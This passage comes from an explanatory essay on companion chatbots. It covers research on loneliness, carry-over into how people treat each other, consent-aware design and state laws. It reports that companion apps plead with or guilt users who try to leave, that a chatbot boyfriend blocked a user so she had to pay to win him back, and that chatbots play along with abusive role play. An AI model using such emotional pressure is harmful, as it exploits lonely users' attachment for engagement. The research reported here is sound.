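The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because everyone used one. On average, participants ended slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the season or the holidays might explain both changes. Dependence was also low, averaging 1.45 after the first week on a scale that starts at 1. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, and a month of short daily conversations with ChatGPT is very different from a year of evenings with Arthur.

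### Does heavy use make people lonely?

In the trial, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent at the end, and they socialised less. But nobody assigned them to use it more. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and some of the teenagers in the Reddit posts gave loneliness as their reason for starting.

Fang and colleagues took starting loneliness into account, which rules out the simplest version of this objection, but events during the month could still have affected both chatbot use and loneliness. A participant whose flatmate moved out in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for longer and feel lonelier by the fourth. Her results would look the same as those of someone the chatbot had made lonelier.

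Both explanations can be true. Loneliness might lead Gwen to talk to Arthur, and the hours with Arthur might leave her with fewer friends to call. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to change how much people use a companion, for example by asking a random half of its regular users to cut down, and then follow everyone for months.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites a more recent randomised experiment, *Love, Actually?* (2026), in which Jiang and colleagues studied how AI companions affect real-life romance. For some groups, though not all, investing in a relationship with a companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence that companions can displace human relationships than the link with heavy use in Fang and colleagues' trial.

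Researchers also have little data on how attachments develop, because most conversations with chatbots are private. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is instead using court documents and simulated conversations to look for early warning signs. Court cases can show how an attachment went badly wrong, but they leave out people whose attachments did not go badly wrong.

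### Why an undemanding partner pleads

A companion chatbot will never need a lift to the hospital, but it may ask its user not to go to bed. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, which reports interviews with 16 young adults who had dated chatbots, contains many such pleas. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did. Participants also said their companions kept ending replies with a question.

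Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika in which emotional dependence often involved seeing the chatbot as having needs that the user had to meet. These companions ask for more conversation, and a user can meet most of their demands by typing a sentence. They don't ask the user to visit a partner's mother, share the rent or give up a Saturday. Being needed by something that takes so little effort may even be part of the attraction. Someone might therefore choose a companion because it is easy and then keep using it because leaving feels unkind.

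De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. An AI model played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with a chatbot and then sent a stock farewell. The researchers did this 200 times per app and counted the replies that used emotional pressure to hold the user back. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, and in none on Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the rate to 31%.

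The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 people to test whether such replies work. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or with one of five tactics from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | How often apps used the tactic, as a share of manipulative replies | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
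|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

(Some replies used more than one tactic. The experiment left out a sixth, ignoring the goodbye, which was rare.)

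The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement applies only to the number of messages, which rose from a baseline of about one for every four people. Time spent rose at most about sixfold, an increase of 82 seconds. Participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, so they may have been easier to delay than people who had a real reason to leave.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", but enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Anger made people send more messages, often to tell Jessie off, but didn't make them stay longer. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants said again that they were leaving, many of them politely. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight that evening.

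Guilt had no measurable effect, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short to feel responsible for Jessie. Guilt may matter more in a long relationship. In the Reddit posts attributed to teenagers, one person felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real.

The two tactics the apps used most delayed people least. If companies had carefully tuned their farewells to keep people talking, "one more thing" should be far more common. Many of the pleas may instead come from the persona and the fiction in the model's training data, in which a lover seldom accepts a goodbye without comment. Companies that earn money from longer use still have little reason to remove these pleas, though Flourish's result suggests they could remove them.

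A company's intentions are clearer when its own staff wrote the text. Shen and colleagues report that when users tried to delete a Character.AI account, a pop-up warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared". *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* uses the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship. One participant's chatbot boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay. The company profited from these arguments, but her account doesn't show whether it planned this.

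Such tactics may also drive users away. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to leave the app for good and criticise it to others, especially when the message was needy or coercive.

### When a chatbot is the best company available

Gwen might say that Arthur is the best company she can get. Suppose her choir has folded and she can't go out in the evenings because her husband has dementia. Two hours with Arthur then replace two hours of television, and it would be strange to call her dependent just because of the hours she spends. Namvarpour and colleagues note that researchers similarly caution that heavy use is not harmful unless it causes distress or impairment.

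Some of the Reddit posts support her. One person had used an app to manage their mental health and was left without a replacement when the company restricted minors' access. Chatbots can also lead people towards human company. Another user practised romantic conversations with an AI and gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

Still, people can be wrong about how few alternatives they have. One participant in Shen and colleagues' study had moved away and gone years without kind human company. The chatbot made them feel loved, and they wondered why people had refused them the kindness a robot offered. Later they deleted the app, got in touch with old friends and made new ones. The chatbot may well have been a reasonable choice during the worst years, but the old friends had been there to contact, and a user whose companion is always willing to talk doesn't have to find that out.

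Others, such as someone with a severe disability and no family, may have no alternatives. For them, how safely they can rely on a companion matters more than whether they should use one. One user in the posts attributed to teenagers kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. If Arthur's maker doubles the price, Gwen may pay it for the same reason, and if the company closes the app, she will have nobody to talk to that evening.

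## Whether habits formed with chatbots carry over to people

Carry-over is a change in how someone treats people, or in what they expect from them, caused by what they did with a chatbot. For example, suppose Gwen has spent a year of evenings with her chatbot, Arthur. She rings an old friend, who is tired, talks mostly about her bad knee and can't meet until the week after next. Gwen might find this harder to put up with than she did before Arthur.

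The usual argument for carry-over has three premises:

1. Users practise with a partner that never needs or refuses anything.
2. They come to expect the same from people.
3. These expectations make them treat people worse or damage their relationships.

Evidence for one premise isn't evidence for the next. Gwen might expect more of her friend and still be just as kind to her.

### What users don't practise

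Smith and colleagues, who study relationships at the University of California, Los Angeles, compare relationships with chatbots to what psychologists have learned about close human relationships. Partners in a close relationship influence each other strongly, often, over a long time and through many kinds of activity. A chatbot can change a user's moods and habits, but the user can change only what the chatbot says and can't make its life go better or worse.

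She therefore gets no practice at negotiating. If she and her friend are planning a weekend away and only one of them can manage hills, they have to agree on a trip that suits both, whereas Arthur will go anywhere. She can't make sacrifices for him either. Giving something up for a partner can feel good and strengthen the relationship, and some research links supporting other people to a longer life.

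Arthur also never chose her. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people talked for 20 minutes with another person, face to face or online, or with a Replika chatbot. The chatbot conversations had the most positive tone, but participants liked the human partners more. People may value warmth more when it comes from someone who could have withheld it.

The first premise is largely right about negotiation and sacrifice, but "never" is too strong. Filters block some requests, personas can be stubborn, and some companions send messages begging users not to log off. Users who choose the weaker role in a romance are hardly practising command. But a chatbot can't give a refusal of its own that the user has to accept.

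Chatbots also seldom object to abuse. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used an automated tool to score conversations that users had shared, and about 27% contained extremely harmful content, such as harassment or violent language. Users usually introduced it, and the chatbots tended to play along. People don't share a typical selection of their chats, though, and the tool may not distinguish cruelty from a villain's lines in a story.

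Most users also get practice elsewhere. In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 59% of the 1,182 Character.AI users surveyed had a romantic partner. They may still have to compromise with that partner, even if they never have to with a chatbot.

### Whether expectations change

One conversation with a flattering chatbot can make people expect to work harder to be understood by a friend. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 592 people to describe a personal problem and name someone they would normally take it to. Each person then discussed the problem with either a chatbot that affirmed their views or a neutral one. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make their friend, relative or partner understand, and felt more strongly than the others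 did that they had already talked about the problem enough.

The first effect had a size of d = 0.18 and the second d = 0.26, where

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation within the groups.

If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a random member of the first group has a Φ(d/√2) chance of scoring higher than a random member of the second, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.18 this chance is 55%, compared with 50% if the two chatbots had the same effect.

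The researchers also ran a three-week study with 1,364 Americans. Some had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had none. At the end, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people who had talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20).

The likely reason is that people compared the chatbot with the people they knew. Those in the neutral group felt better understood by the people they knew than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the affirming group the gap was only 0.13 points, though there was no clear sign that this group felt less understood by other people.

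This is good evidence that the second premise can be true, though the effect is small. These chatbots gave advice and kept no memory between conversations, so they were not much like Arthur. The researchers also chose topics where approval might be unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Comparing an affirming chatbot with a neutral one doesn't show whether people would have been happier with no chatbot.

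People with AI partners describe larger changes. One young adult in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said of an ideal partner, "I wanted her to be a little more obedient." A woman whose companion played a multimillionaire CEO felt that it had distorted her sense of what a real partner might be like. Another participant thought that continuing to see people as well as the AI gave a clearer idea of what humans can realistically do.

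*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) also reported mixed results from interviews. Some participants measured human partners against the AI and became less tolerant of friction, while eight saw an AI romance as a complement to a human one. People who describe how their wishes changed can't know what they would have wanted without the chatbot.

A randomised trial could test whether habits formed with chatbots carry over to people, and the closest one found no overall change. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ clearly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger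 effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. But how humanlike they found it was unrelated to their scores on a separate questionnaire about their social lives, so the reported benefits may partly reflect how they saw their relationships rather than changes in them.

The trial was too small to rule out the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the smallest difference that a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

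2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations,

which is more than twice as large.

### How people treat the next person

Higher expectations can be good for someone. In *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, a study of Chinese women with AI partners, one woman said she used to worry about pleasing her boyfriend. After her time with an AI companion, she concluded that a healthy relationship needs mutual respect. If this leads her to leave a man who doesn't respect her, her higher expectations will have ended a relationship but improved her life. The third premise therefore needs separate evidence, preferably about how people behave.

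Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by not cooperating when the other does. Across two experiments, 4,171 people played ten rounds with a partner they believed was either a bot or a person, then ten rounds with a real person. The first partner was always a simple program that always cooperated, never cooperated, chose at random, or copied the participant's previous move (tit for tat).

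People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the next person. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of people who thought they had played a human. Some of that gap may have come from suspicion that the second partner was also a bot. The second experiment removed this difference in suspicion, and the ratio was 0.74. At that ratio, people who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would cooperate about 53% of the time. Lower empathy for the bot explained part of the effect.

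The first partner's behaviour also affected later cooperation. In the second experiment, people whose first partner had always cooperated had 1.6 times the odds of cooperating with the next person as people whose first partner had acted at random. The ratio was 1.93 for people whose first partner had played tit for tat, though the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance. Both benefits faded within a few rounds.

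People exploited the always-cooperative bots more than they exploited partners they believed were human, even though both behaved the same way. But they were no more selfish towards the next person after a compliant partner than after an unpredictable one. Thinking of the partner as a machine was what made them more selfish, which is a problem for the carry-over argument because it assumes the partner's compliance causes the harm.

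*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,261 people spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with GPT-4. Half of them believed their partner was a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption by someone else. Those who knew they had worked with an AI gave lower ratings than those who believed they had worked with a person (d between 0.21 and 0.24), and had also been more demanding towards their partner. Participants gave the ratings straight afterwards, so the effect might have lasted only a few hours.

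Neither pair of experiments included people who had no first partner, so it is unclear whether working with a machine made people less kind or working with a supposed human made them kinder. The tasks were also brief and had little to do with companionship.

In the most relevant test, a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used an affirming chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or try less to see that person's side, than people who used a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues found that approving advice left people less willing to repair a quarrel, but they compared it with disapproving advice.

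### Time with other people

Relationships can also suffer because people spend less time on them. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues found no such change, but three weeks is short. Zhang and colleagues surveyed their Character.AI users again about a year later, and 439 of the original 1,182 replied. Those who used chatbots more intensively at that point spent less time with people in person, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. People who spent less time with others reported lower well-being, by about 0.14 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives

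−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02,

so the loss of well-being through this route is tiny, even if chatbots caused all of it.

The study measured time with people only in the second survey, so it can't show that this time fell after chatbot use rose. Heavier users were also less likely to return for the second survey. The study corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't fully make up for what is unknown about the people who didn't return.

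Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant availability could make the give and take of human relationships seem unrewarding, but they didn't measure expectations. The randomised experiment by Jiang and colleagues found that companions sometimes displaced human romance. That can happen without any change in what users expect of people, because chatbots can take up time that users would otherwise spend with a partner.

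### Sexual attitudes and aggression

Critics worry most that companion chatbots could change how users respond to a real person's sexual refusal, what they believe about consent, or whether they abuse a partner. No published experiment or long-term study appears to have tested any of these effects.

The proposed mechanisms are plausible, but Smith and colleagues say that researchers have yet to document whether problematic behaviour with chatbots generalises to people. Knox and colleagues suggest that users whose companions accept a subordinate role might try to recreate this arrangement with people. In an opinion article, Kuznetsova argues that some users could practise violating boundaries that real women would defend. Smith and colleagues also cite a warning that chatbots teach users to see consent as something they get by making the right moves and persisting. A user who regenerates Edda's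 reply until she accepts what she had refused is doing something close to this.

The closest evidence from ordinary life concerns children and voice assistants. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) describes research that followed 18 families for an average of 58 weeks. Children who barked commands at the assistant sometimes used the same aggressive tone with friends and family. One parent said their son would start shouting if ignored, apparently because shouting worked on the device. But children without voice assistants also shout at their parents, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't establish that the devices caused this behavior.

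### Violent games and pornography

Kuznetsova says we know that internet pornography has increased sexual violence. Meta-analyses disagree on whether the two are linked. *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression in General Population Studies* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) combined 22 studies and found a correlation of about 0.28 between pornography use and sexual aggression. *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (Ferguson and Hartley, 2022) found no good evidence of a link for non-violent pornography and a weak link for violent pornography. It couldn't determine whether violent pornography makes men aggressive or aggressive men seek it out.

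The estimates for violent games are smaller. *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 studies of more than 17,000 young people. Violent play predicted later aggression with a standardised coefficient of about 0.08, after allowing for earlier aggression and other factors. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) put the correlation at about 0.06. Squared, that means game play would account for about 0.36 per cent of the variation in aggression. The two estimates are similar, but the teams disagree about whether an effect this small matters.

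These figures are a reason not to assume large effects, but they can't be applied directly to chatbots. A viewer watches a scene someone else wrote, whereas a chatbot user writes his own lines and gets approving replies. Flirting with a companion is also almost the same activity as texting a date, while pressing a button on a controller is very different from punching someone. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, note that people increasingly talk to one another through interfaces that closely resemble chatbots', which may blur the difference between talking to a chatbot and talking to a person.

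Interaction could also reduce the harm. Unlike a film, a chatbot can ask the user whether he is all right or tell him that he has gone too far, if its maker wants it to.

### Whether users keep the two apart

Lima and Morisseau think there is little evidence that people who insult AI assistants go on to treat people the same way. They cite an early study by De Angeli and Brahnam, in which insults and sexual remarks were far more common and aggressive in conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky than in conversations between people. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that users knew their words were harmless. If so, the users still distinguished chatbots from people, and some of the insults may have been play.

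Guingrich and Graziano reply that people respond to humanlike machines partly automatically. Someone may deny that a chatbot has a mind while still using the same social habits as with a person, and those habits could carry over. The experiments with bots give this some support, because participants who knew they were dealing with a machine still treated the next person slightly worse. But a slight and perhaps brief effect is compatible with most people keeping fiction and life apart most of the time. (The moral argument from character doesn't depend on this.)

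A harder problem for the carry-over argument is that chatbots may attract people who already have the attitudes that chatbots are said to cause. In a survey cited by Smith and colleagues, people with more hostile sexist attitudes were more interested in a sexual relationship with a robot. Lima and Morisseau cite research in which people who abused robots online were also more abusive in their other tweets. The researchers attributed this to antisocial tendencies.

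*The Cost of Virtual Connection* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that 15.2% of respondents to a survey of American singles had used AI as a romantic partner. This was more common among those who were burnt out from dating and not looking for a relationship, so a comparison with other singles could find that users date less even if chatbots had no effect on them. Surveys also link romantic use to depression and loneliness, but Brian Willoughby, who worked on one of them, told PsyPost that the direction of the link is unclear (*Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*).

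Even if people choose chatbots that suit their existing attitudes, using them could still affect how they treat other people. A man who resents women might choose a chatbot girlfriend that never contradicts him, then become more resentful because he is never contradicted. To tell whether this happened, researchers would need to know how resentful he was before he started using it.

### Practice for people who find people hard

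A very shy person may do well to start with a partner that makes few demands. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, students worried less about the impression they made when talking to Replika than when talking to a person. One Replika user said they had "blossomed" and now did things they had once been afraid to do. Linthicum reports that participants at the Stanford workshop discussed low-stakes practice of social skills as one benefit, and that a central theme was that companions should prepare people for human connection, not replace it.

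The best evidence comes from *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2024), which tested a tool that simulates an opponent for people to argue with and suggests other ways to respond. In a trial with 40 participants, some practised with the tool and others read lecture material on the same theory of conflict. In a later conflict without the tool's help, those who had practised used 67% fewer competitive strategies that escalate a quarrel, and about twice as many cooperative ones. So good habits can carry over from a simulation.

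The trial was small and tested a training tool, not a companion. The tool's opponent created friction, which companions usually don't. Shy users could ask a companion to do the same, for instance by playing a flatmate who won't wash up, but they would have to choose to make themselves uncomfortable.

Practice with a chatbot may also fail to change how people treat each other. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots held 553 conversations with people who had posted toxic comments online. The chatbots often suggested better ways to behave, and many users thanked them, while others found them condescending. Even the users who thanked a chatbot may not follow its advice in their next argument, because that is harder than thanking it.

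Few developers have built tools for rehearsing consent. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and partner or sexual violence. Of the 26 about building a chatbot, 17 dealt only with help after violence had happened. The other nine covered preventing it or spotting it early, a category that includes teaching people to communicate consent and set boundaries. One of these chatbots placed students in simulated risky situations around their campus and explained how a bystander could step in.

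Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that lonely or socially anxious people, who have the most to gain from practice, are also the most at risk. They may do better at a party if they use a chatbot to prepare for it, but if they use the chatbot to avoid going, they lose one of their few chances to practise with people.

### How to separate selection from causation

A trial that lets some people choose their chatbot and assigns others at random could measure both. Researchers could create two versions of the same companion. One would go along with whatever the user proposes. The other would suggest its own plans, sometimes disagree, and sometimes decline without letting the user regenerate the response.

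1. Before anyone starts, the researchers measure participants' attitudes to consent and their tolerance of disagreement. They also record each participant discussing a real disagreement with a friend or partner.
2. They randomly divide the participants in half. People in one half choose a version. The researchers assign the other half to a version at random.
3. After six months and a year, they repeat the measurements. They also ask the friend or partner, who doesn't know which version the participant has, how the participant has treated them.

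Half the participants were randomly assigned to either the compliant version or the other one, so a later difference between those two groups is evidence of the chatbot's effect. The other half chose their version, so the difference between their groups also reflects any existing differences between people who wanted a compliant partner and those who didn't.

For example, suppose intolerance of disagreement is 0.5 points higher with the compliant version among people who chose their version, but only 0.1 points higher among people who were assigned one. Then roughly 0.1 of the 0.5 points comes from the chatbot and 0.4 from selection. This assumes the chatbot affects both groups equally, which the measurements from before the trial would help check.

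To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.20, each assigned group would need about

2 × (2.8 / 0.20)² = 392 people

at the end. If 63% dropped out, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, each group would have to start with almost 1,060. Effects on conduct may well be smaller than effects on expectations. For d = 0.05, each group would need about 6,300 people at the end, which probably requires the cooperation of a company that runs a companion app.

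Even this trial would leave out the most worrying cases, because no ethics committee should let researchers assign people to a year of abusive role play. To study those cases, researchers would have to start following people before some of them chose such role play on their own.

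## Designs and laws that bring back limits and disagreement

A companion that sometimes disagrees or declines could be useful outside a research trial too. Companies could build one now with the same training, persona text, stored notes and filters that shape every other companion. Some American states have begun to require parts of this design, mostly for children.

### A remedy for each feature

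Validation, nonjudgment and missing consent each need a separate remedy, because a chatbot trained to disagree with its users may still continue a love scene after a user types "stop".

| Feature | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Warm disagreement | The chatbot sympathises with Nadia about the dinner and tells her to take Ruth's messages down |
| Nonjudgment | Accepting feelings while questioning plans | It doesn't reproach Marek for the wine, but asks what he means when he says he has decided something |
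| Customisation | Character boundaries that last | Edda still won't dance after the user regenerates her reply |
| Missing consent friction | Limits set beforehand, check-ins and a stop word | Priya types her stop word, and Callum disappears until she wants him back |

Preference training tends to reward agreement, so a company that wants its chatbot to disagree warmly has to reward accuracy separately. It also has to keep rewarding warmth, or the chatbot may become cold. Questioning a user's plan is harder, because the chatbot must detect the plan even when the user attributes it to a character in a story.

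A lasting boundary needs a place outside the conversation. In the earlier example, Edda accepted an invitation to dance in 10% of draws, which gave a persistent user a 65% chance of success in ten. Suppose the app saves a note that she has refused and adds it to the text for every later draw, and that this cuts her rate of acceptance to 1%. The chance of at least one acceptance in ten draws is then

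1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

The user could still delete the note. An app could delay the change until the next day, which would stop him from overruling Edda in a moment of annoyance but still let a novelist revise her.

Priya's limits also belong outside the story, and a stop word works best if ordinary software checks for it before the message reaches the model.

*RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models follow the instructions for a role, includes a safeword rule for an undead king character. The king stays in character during ordinary fictional conflict, but must de-escalate at once if the player types the safeword "lantern", asks to stop, gives an age under 18, or shows discomfort or real distress. Mocking the player for any of these, or treating the safeword as a weakness to exploit in the story, is a clear breach. The role also requires the king to treat his world as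 completely real, so a model that follows that instruction too closely could respond to a frightened teenager as if her fear were part of the story.

### One scene under four designs

Suppose Edda plans to row to the mainland in the morning to see her sister. The user has asked her twice to stay, and she has refused both times. He now writes that his character hides her oars.

A fully compliant Edda finds the oars gone, laughs, and says she would rather stay with him anyway. Her refusals have made no difference, and her sister drops out of the story.

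An app that refuses abruptly might classify the missing oars as a kidnapping and replace Edda with a stock message about the rules. A writer who was planning her escape would lose the chapter. A user who would have given the oars back wouldn't get the chance, and he may not know which sentence caused the refusal.

Alternatively, Edda can set the boundary herself. She holds out her hand and says, "Oars. My sister's expecting me, and I don't eat supper with thieves." If he returns the oars, she leaves and comes back on Sunday with a jar of her sister's jam. He has had to accept a plan that wasn't his. Her consent is still simulated, though, and he can regenerate her refusal or treat it as one more obstacle for his hero to overcome.

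The app can also pause the story and show a box outside the chat where he can choose a story in which Edda can't leave, let her go, or stop for the night. This gives the choice to the only person in the conversation who can consent. A novelist can choose the first option and keep writing. But if the box appears every few minutes, users will learn to dismiss it without reading, as people do with cookie notices.

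Edda's own boundary seems best for most quarrels between characters, because it keeps the story going and gives the user something to answer. The pause is better when the app can't tell what the user wants, especially if his own character is the one trapped. An abrupt refusal suits the few things a company should never host, such as sexual role play with a child, because there is nothing to negotiate.

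### Consent as a running conversation

In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat (2025) proposes building such pauses into companion apps. The proposal draws on a January 2025 survey of 344 Character.AI users, whose answers to open-ended questions Bhat sorted into seven overlapping themes.

| Theme | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Seeing oneself reflected in the character | 89.5% |
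| Feeling that user and character grow together | 84.5% |
| Losing control over use | 77.0% |
| Blurred boundaries and confusion about consent | 74.4% |
| Using the chatbot to practise or replace human contact | 63.7% |
| Unease about loving something that can't feel | 56.9% |
| Extreme sexual role play or re-enacting trauma | 30.2% |

One respondent wrote, "I tried setting a boundary, but [the character] kept pushing." Another had role-played scenes that recalled a past trauma and said that complete control over the scenes made them addictive. This complicates the case for letting survivors rehearse alone, because the control that should strengthen their autonomy may also keep them coming back.

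The percentages can't show how common these problems are among Character.AI users, because Bhat recruited on two Reddit forums, one of them for people recovering from heavy use of the app, and asked directly about uncomfortable or unsafe conversations. One researcher initially coded the answers by hand. The survey also didn't ask for ages, so it can't show whether teenagers are worse off. Bhat describes the results as a source of hypotheses.

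Bhat's main proposal is "dynamic consent scaffolding", which treats consent as something the user gives or withdraws throughout the relationship, not just once at the start. Characters would ask about the emotional pace, point out unequal power, invite the user to renegotiate, and periodically remind them that they control the relationship. Bhat also suggests prompts that interrupt the story to remind the user that the character is a language model.

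Some of this would work better outside the character's voice. A chatbot playing a mafia boss is less convincing if it asks about emotional pacing, and if it then ignores the answer, the user is worse off than if it had never asked. Reminders that a chatbot is not human may also backfire. *Beyond Her* (2026) cites a paper by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo titled *Reminders that chatbots are not human can be risky*. Such reminders may not help someone who has turned to a chatbot because she has nobody else.

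Bhat doesn't test the proposal. Researchers could do so by giving one group an app with check-ins and a stop word and another group the same app without them. They would ask everyone to set limits beforehand, then count how often the chatbot crossed those limits and how often users stopped when they wanted to. They would also record complaints about interruptions, because users may switch off a safeguard that irritates them.

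Some evidence suggests that companies can at least make chatbots more careful. JCOTS cites a 2025 study in which researchers posed as teenagers in crisis with 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion apps. The general assistants also referred users to specific services more often (73.3% against 11.1%). The study shows that many companion apps fell well short of what other chatbots could already do, but not that the better replies kept anyone safe.

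### When Replika changed its mind

Replika's 2023 update shows that a sudden limit can distress users. In early February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Around the same time, Replika chatbots everywhere began refusing erotic role play that they had accepted the week before. Users publicly grieved for their partners, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted contacts for suicide prevention. In March, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, let users go back to the old version, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

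The restriction also seems to have reduced sexual harassment by Replikas. Much of the harm it caused came from how the company introduced it. The company gave no warning, applied one rule to people who wanted opposite things, and let each user's own companion deliver the rejection.

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, found similar distress among people whose AI partners run on general assistants, mostly ChatGPT. They analysed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants found new guardrails and the withdrawal of old models more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public. In response, some rewrote their companion's instructions or moved it to another company's chatbot. The participants belonged to communities built around AI relationships, so casual users may mind these changes much less.

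A company can soften a change by announcing it early, explaining it in its own name, and letting users take their history with them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends portable data and technical and emotional support for leaving. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance that pays to keep the servers running after a product closes, or a contract that obliges the company to release the code. They also consider companions that grow more independent over time, or whose stories reach a natural end. Arthur, for example, might take a job in another town and write less often. That would leave Gwen more evenings for the choir, though she might start again with someone else.

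Knox and colleagues also suggest that if users learn a company has placed any artificial limit on their companion, they may feel they ought to free it, and may remove useful safeguards in the process. Users are more likely to feel this way if the companion pleads against the limit, so companies should design it not to.

### An age limit and an abandoned adult mode

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, including how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content controls worked perfectly. Its stated concern therefore included open-ended chat itself, as well as sexual or violent material. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), which also describes the two-hour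 cap, points out that the change came after the Setzer lawsuit.

Four weeks' notice was better than none, but a teenager who relied on a character each night still lost it, even if their conversations had been gentle. A strict limit also protects children only if the company can tell they are children.

OpenAI instead planned to loosen its rules, announcing in the same month that ChatGPT would offer mature content to age-verified adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented this as a way to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI abandoned the "adult mode" in March 2026. According to Lee and colleagues, the reasons cited included users becoming too attached, psychosis, a decline in social contact, and the power that companies gain over people's most intimate conversations. Each of these could apply to adults as well as children, which suggests that better age checks alone would not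 have saved the plan. But OpenAI dropped the feature before anyone had built a relationship around it, so the decision harmed users far less than Replika's did.

### What American states regulate

Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the 12 companion chatbot laws that states had passed by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

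| What the law regulates | Usual duty | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Washington: stop chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone |
| Crisis response | Detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help | Oregon: take further steps, based on clinical practice, if the user continues |
| Minors | Protect users whom the company knows or should know are under 18 | Colorado: make reasonable efforts to estimate every user's age |
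| Sexual content | Take reasonable measures to keep explicit material from minors | Connecticut: don't offer minors a chatbot that could foreseeably engage in specified harmful interactions |
| Design | Limit rewards and emotional pressure aimed at minors | New York, from January 2027: no flattery or simulated feelings for minors |

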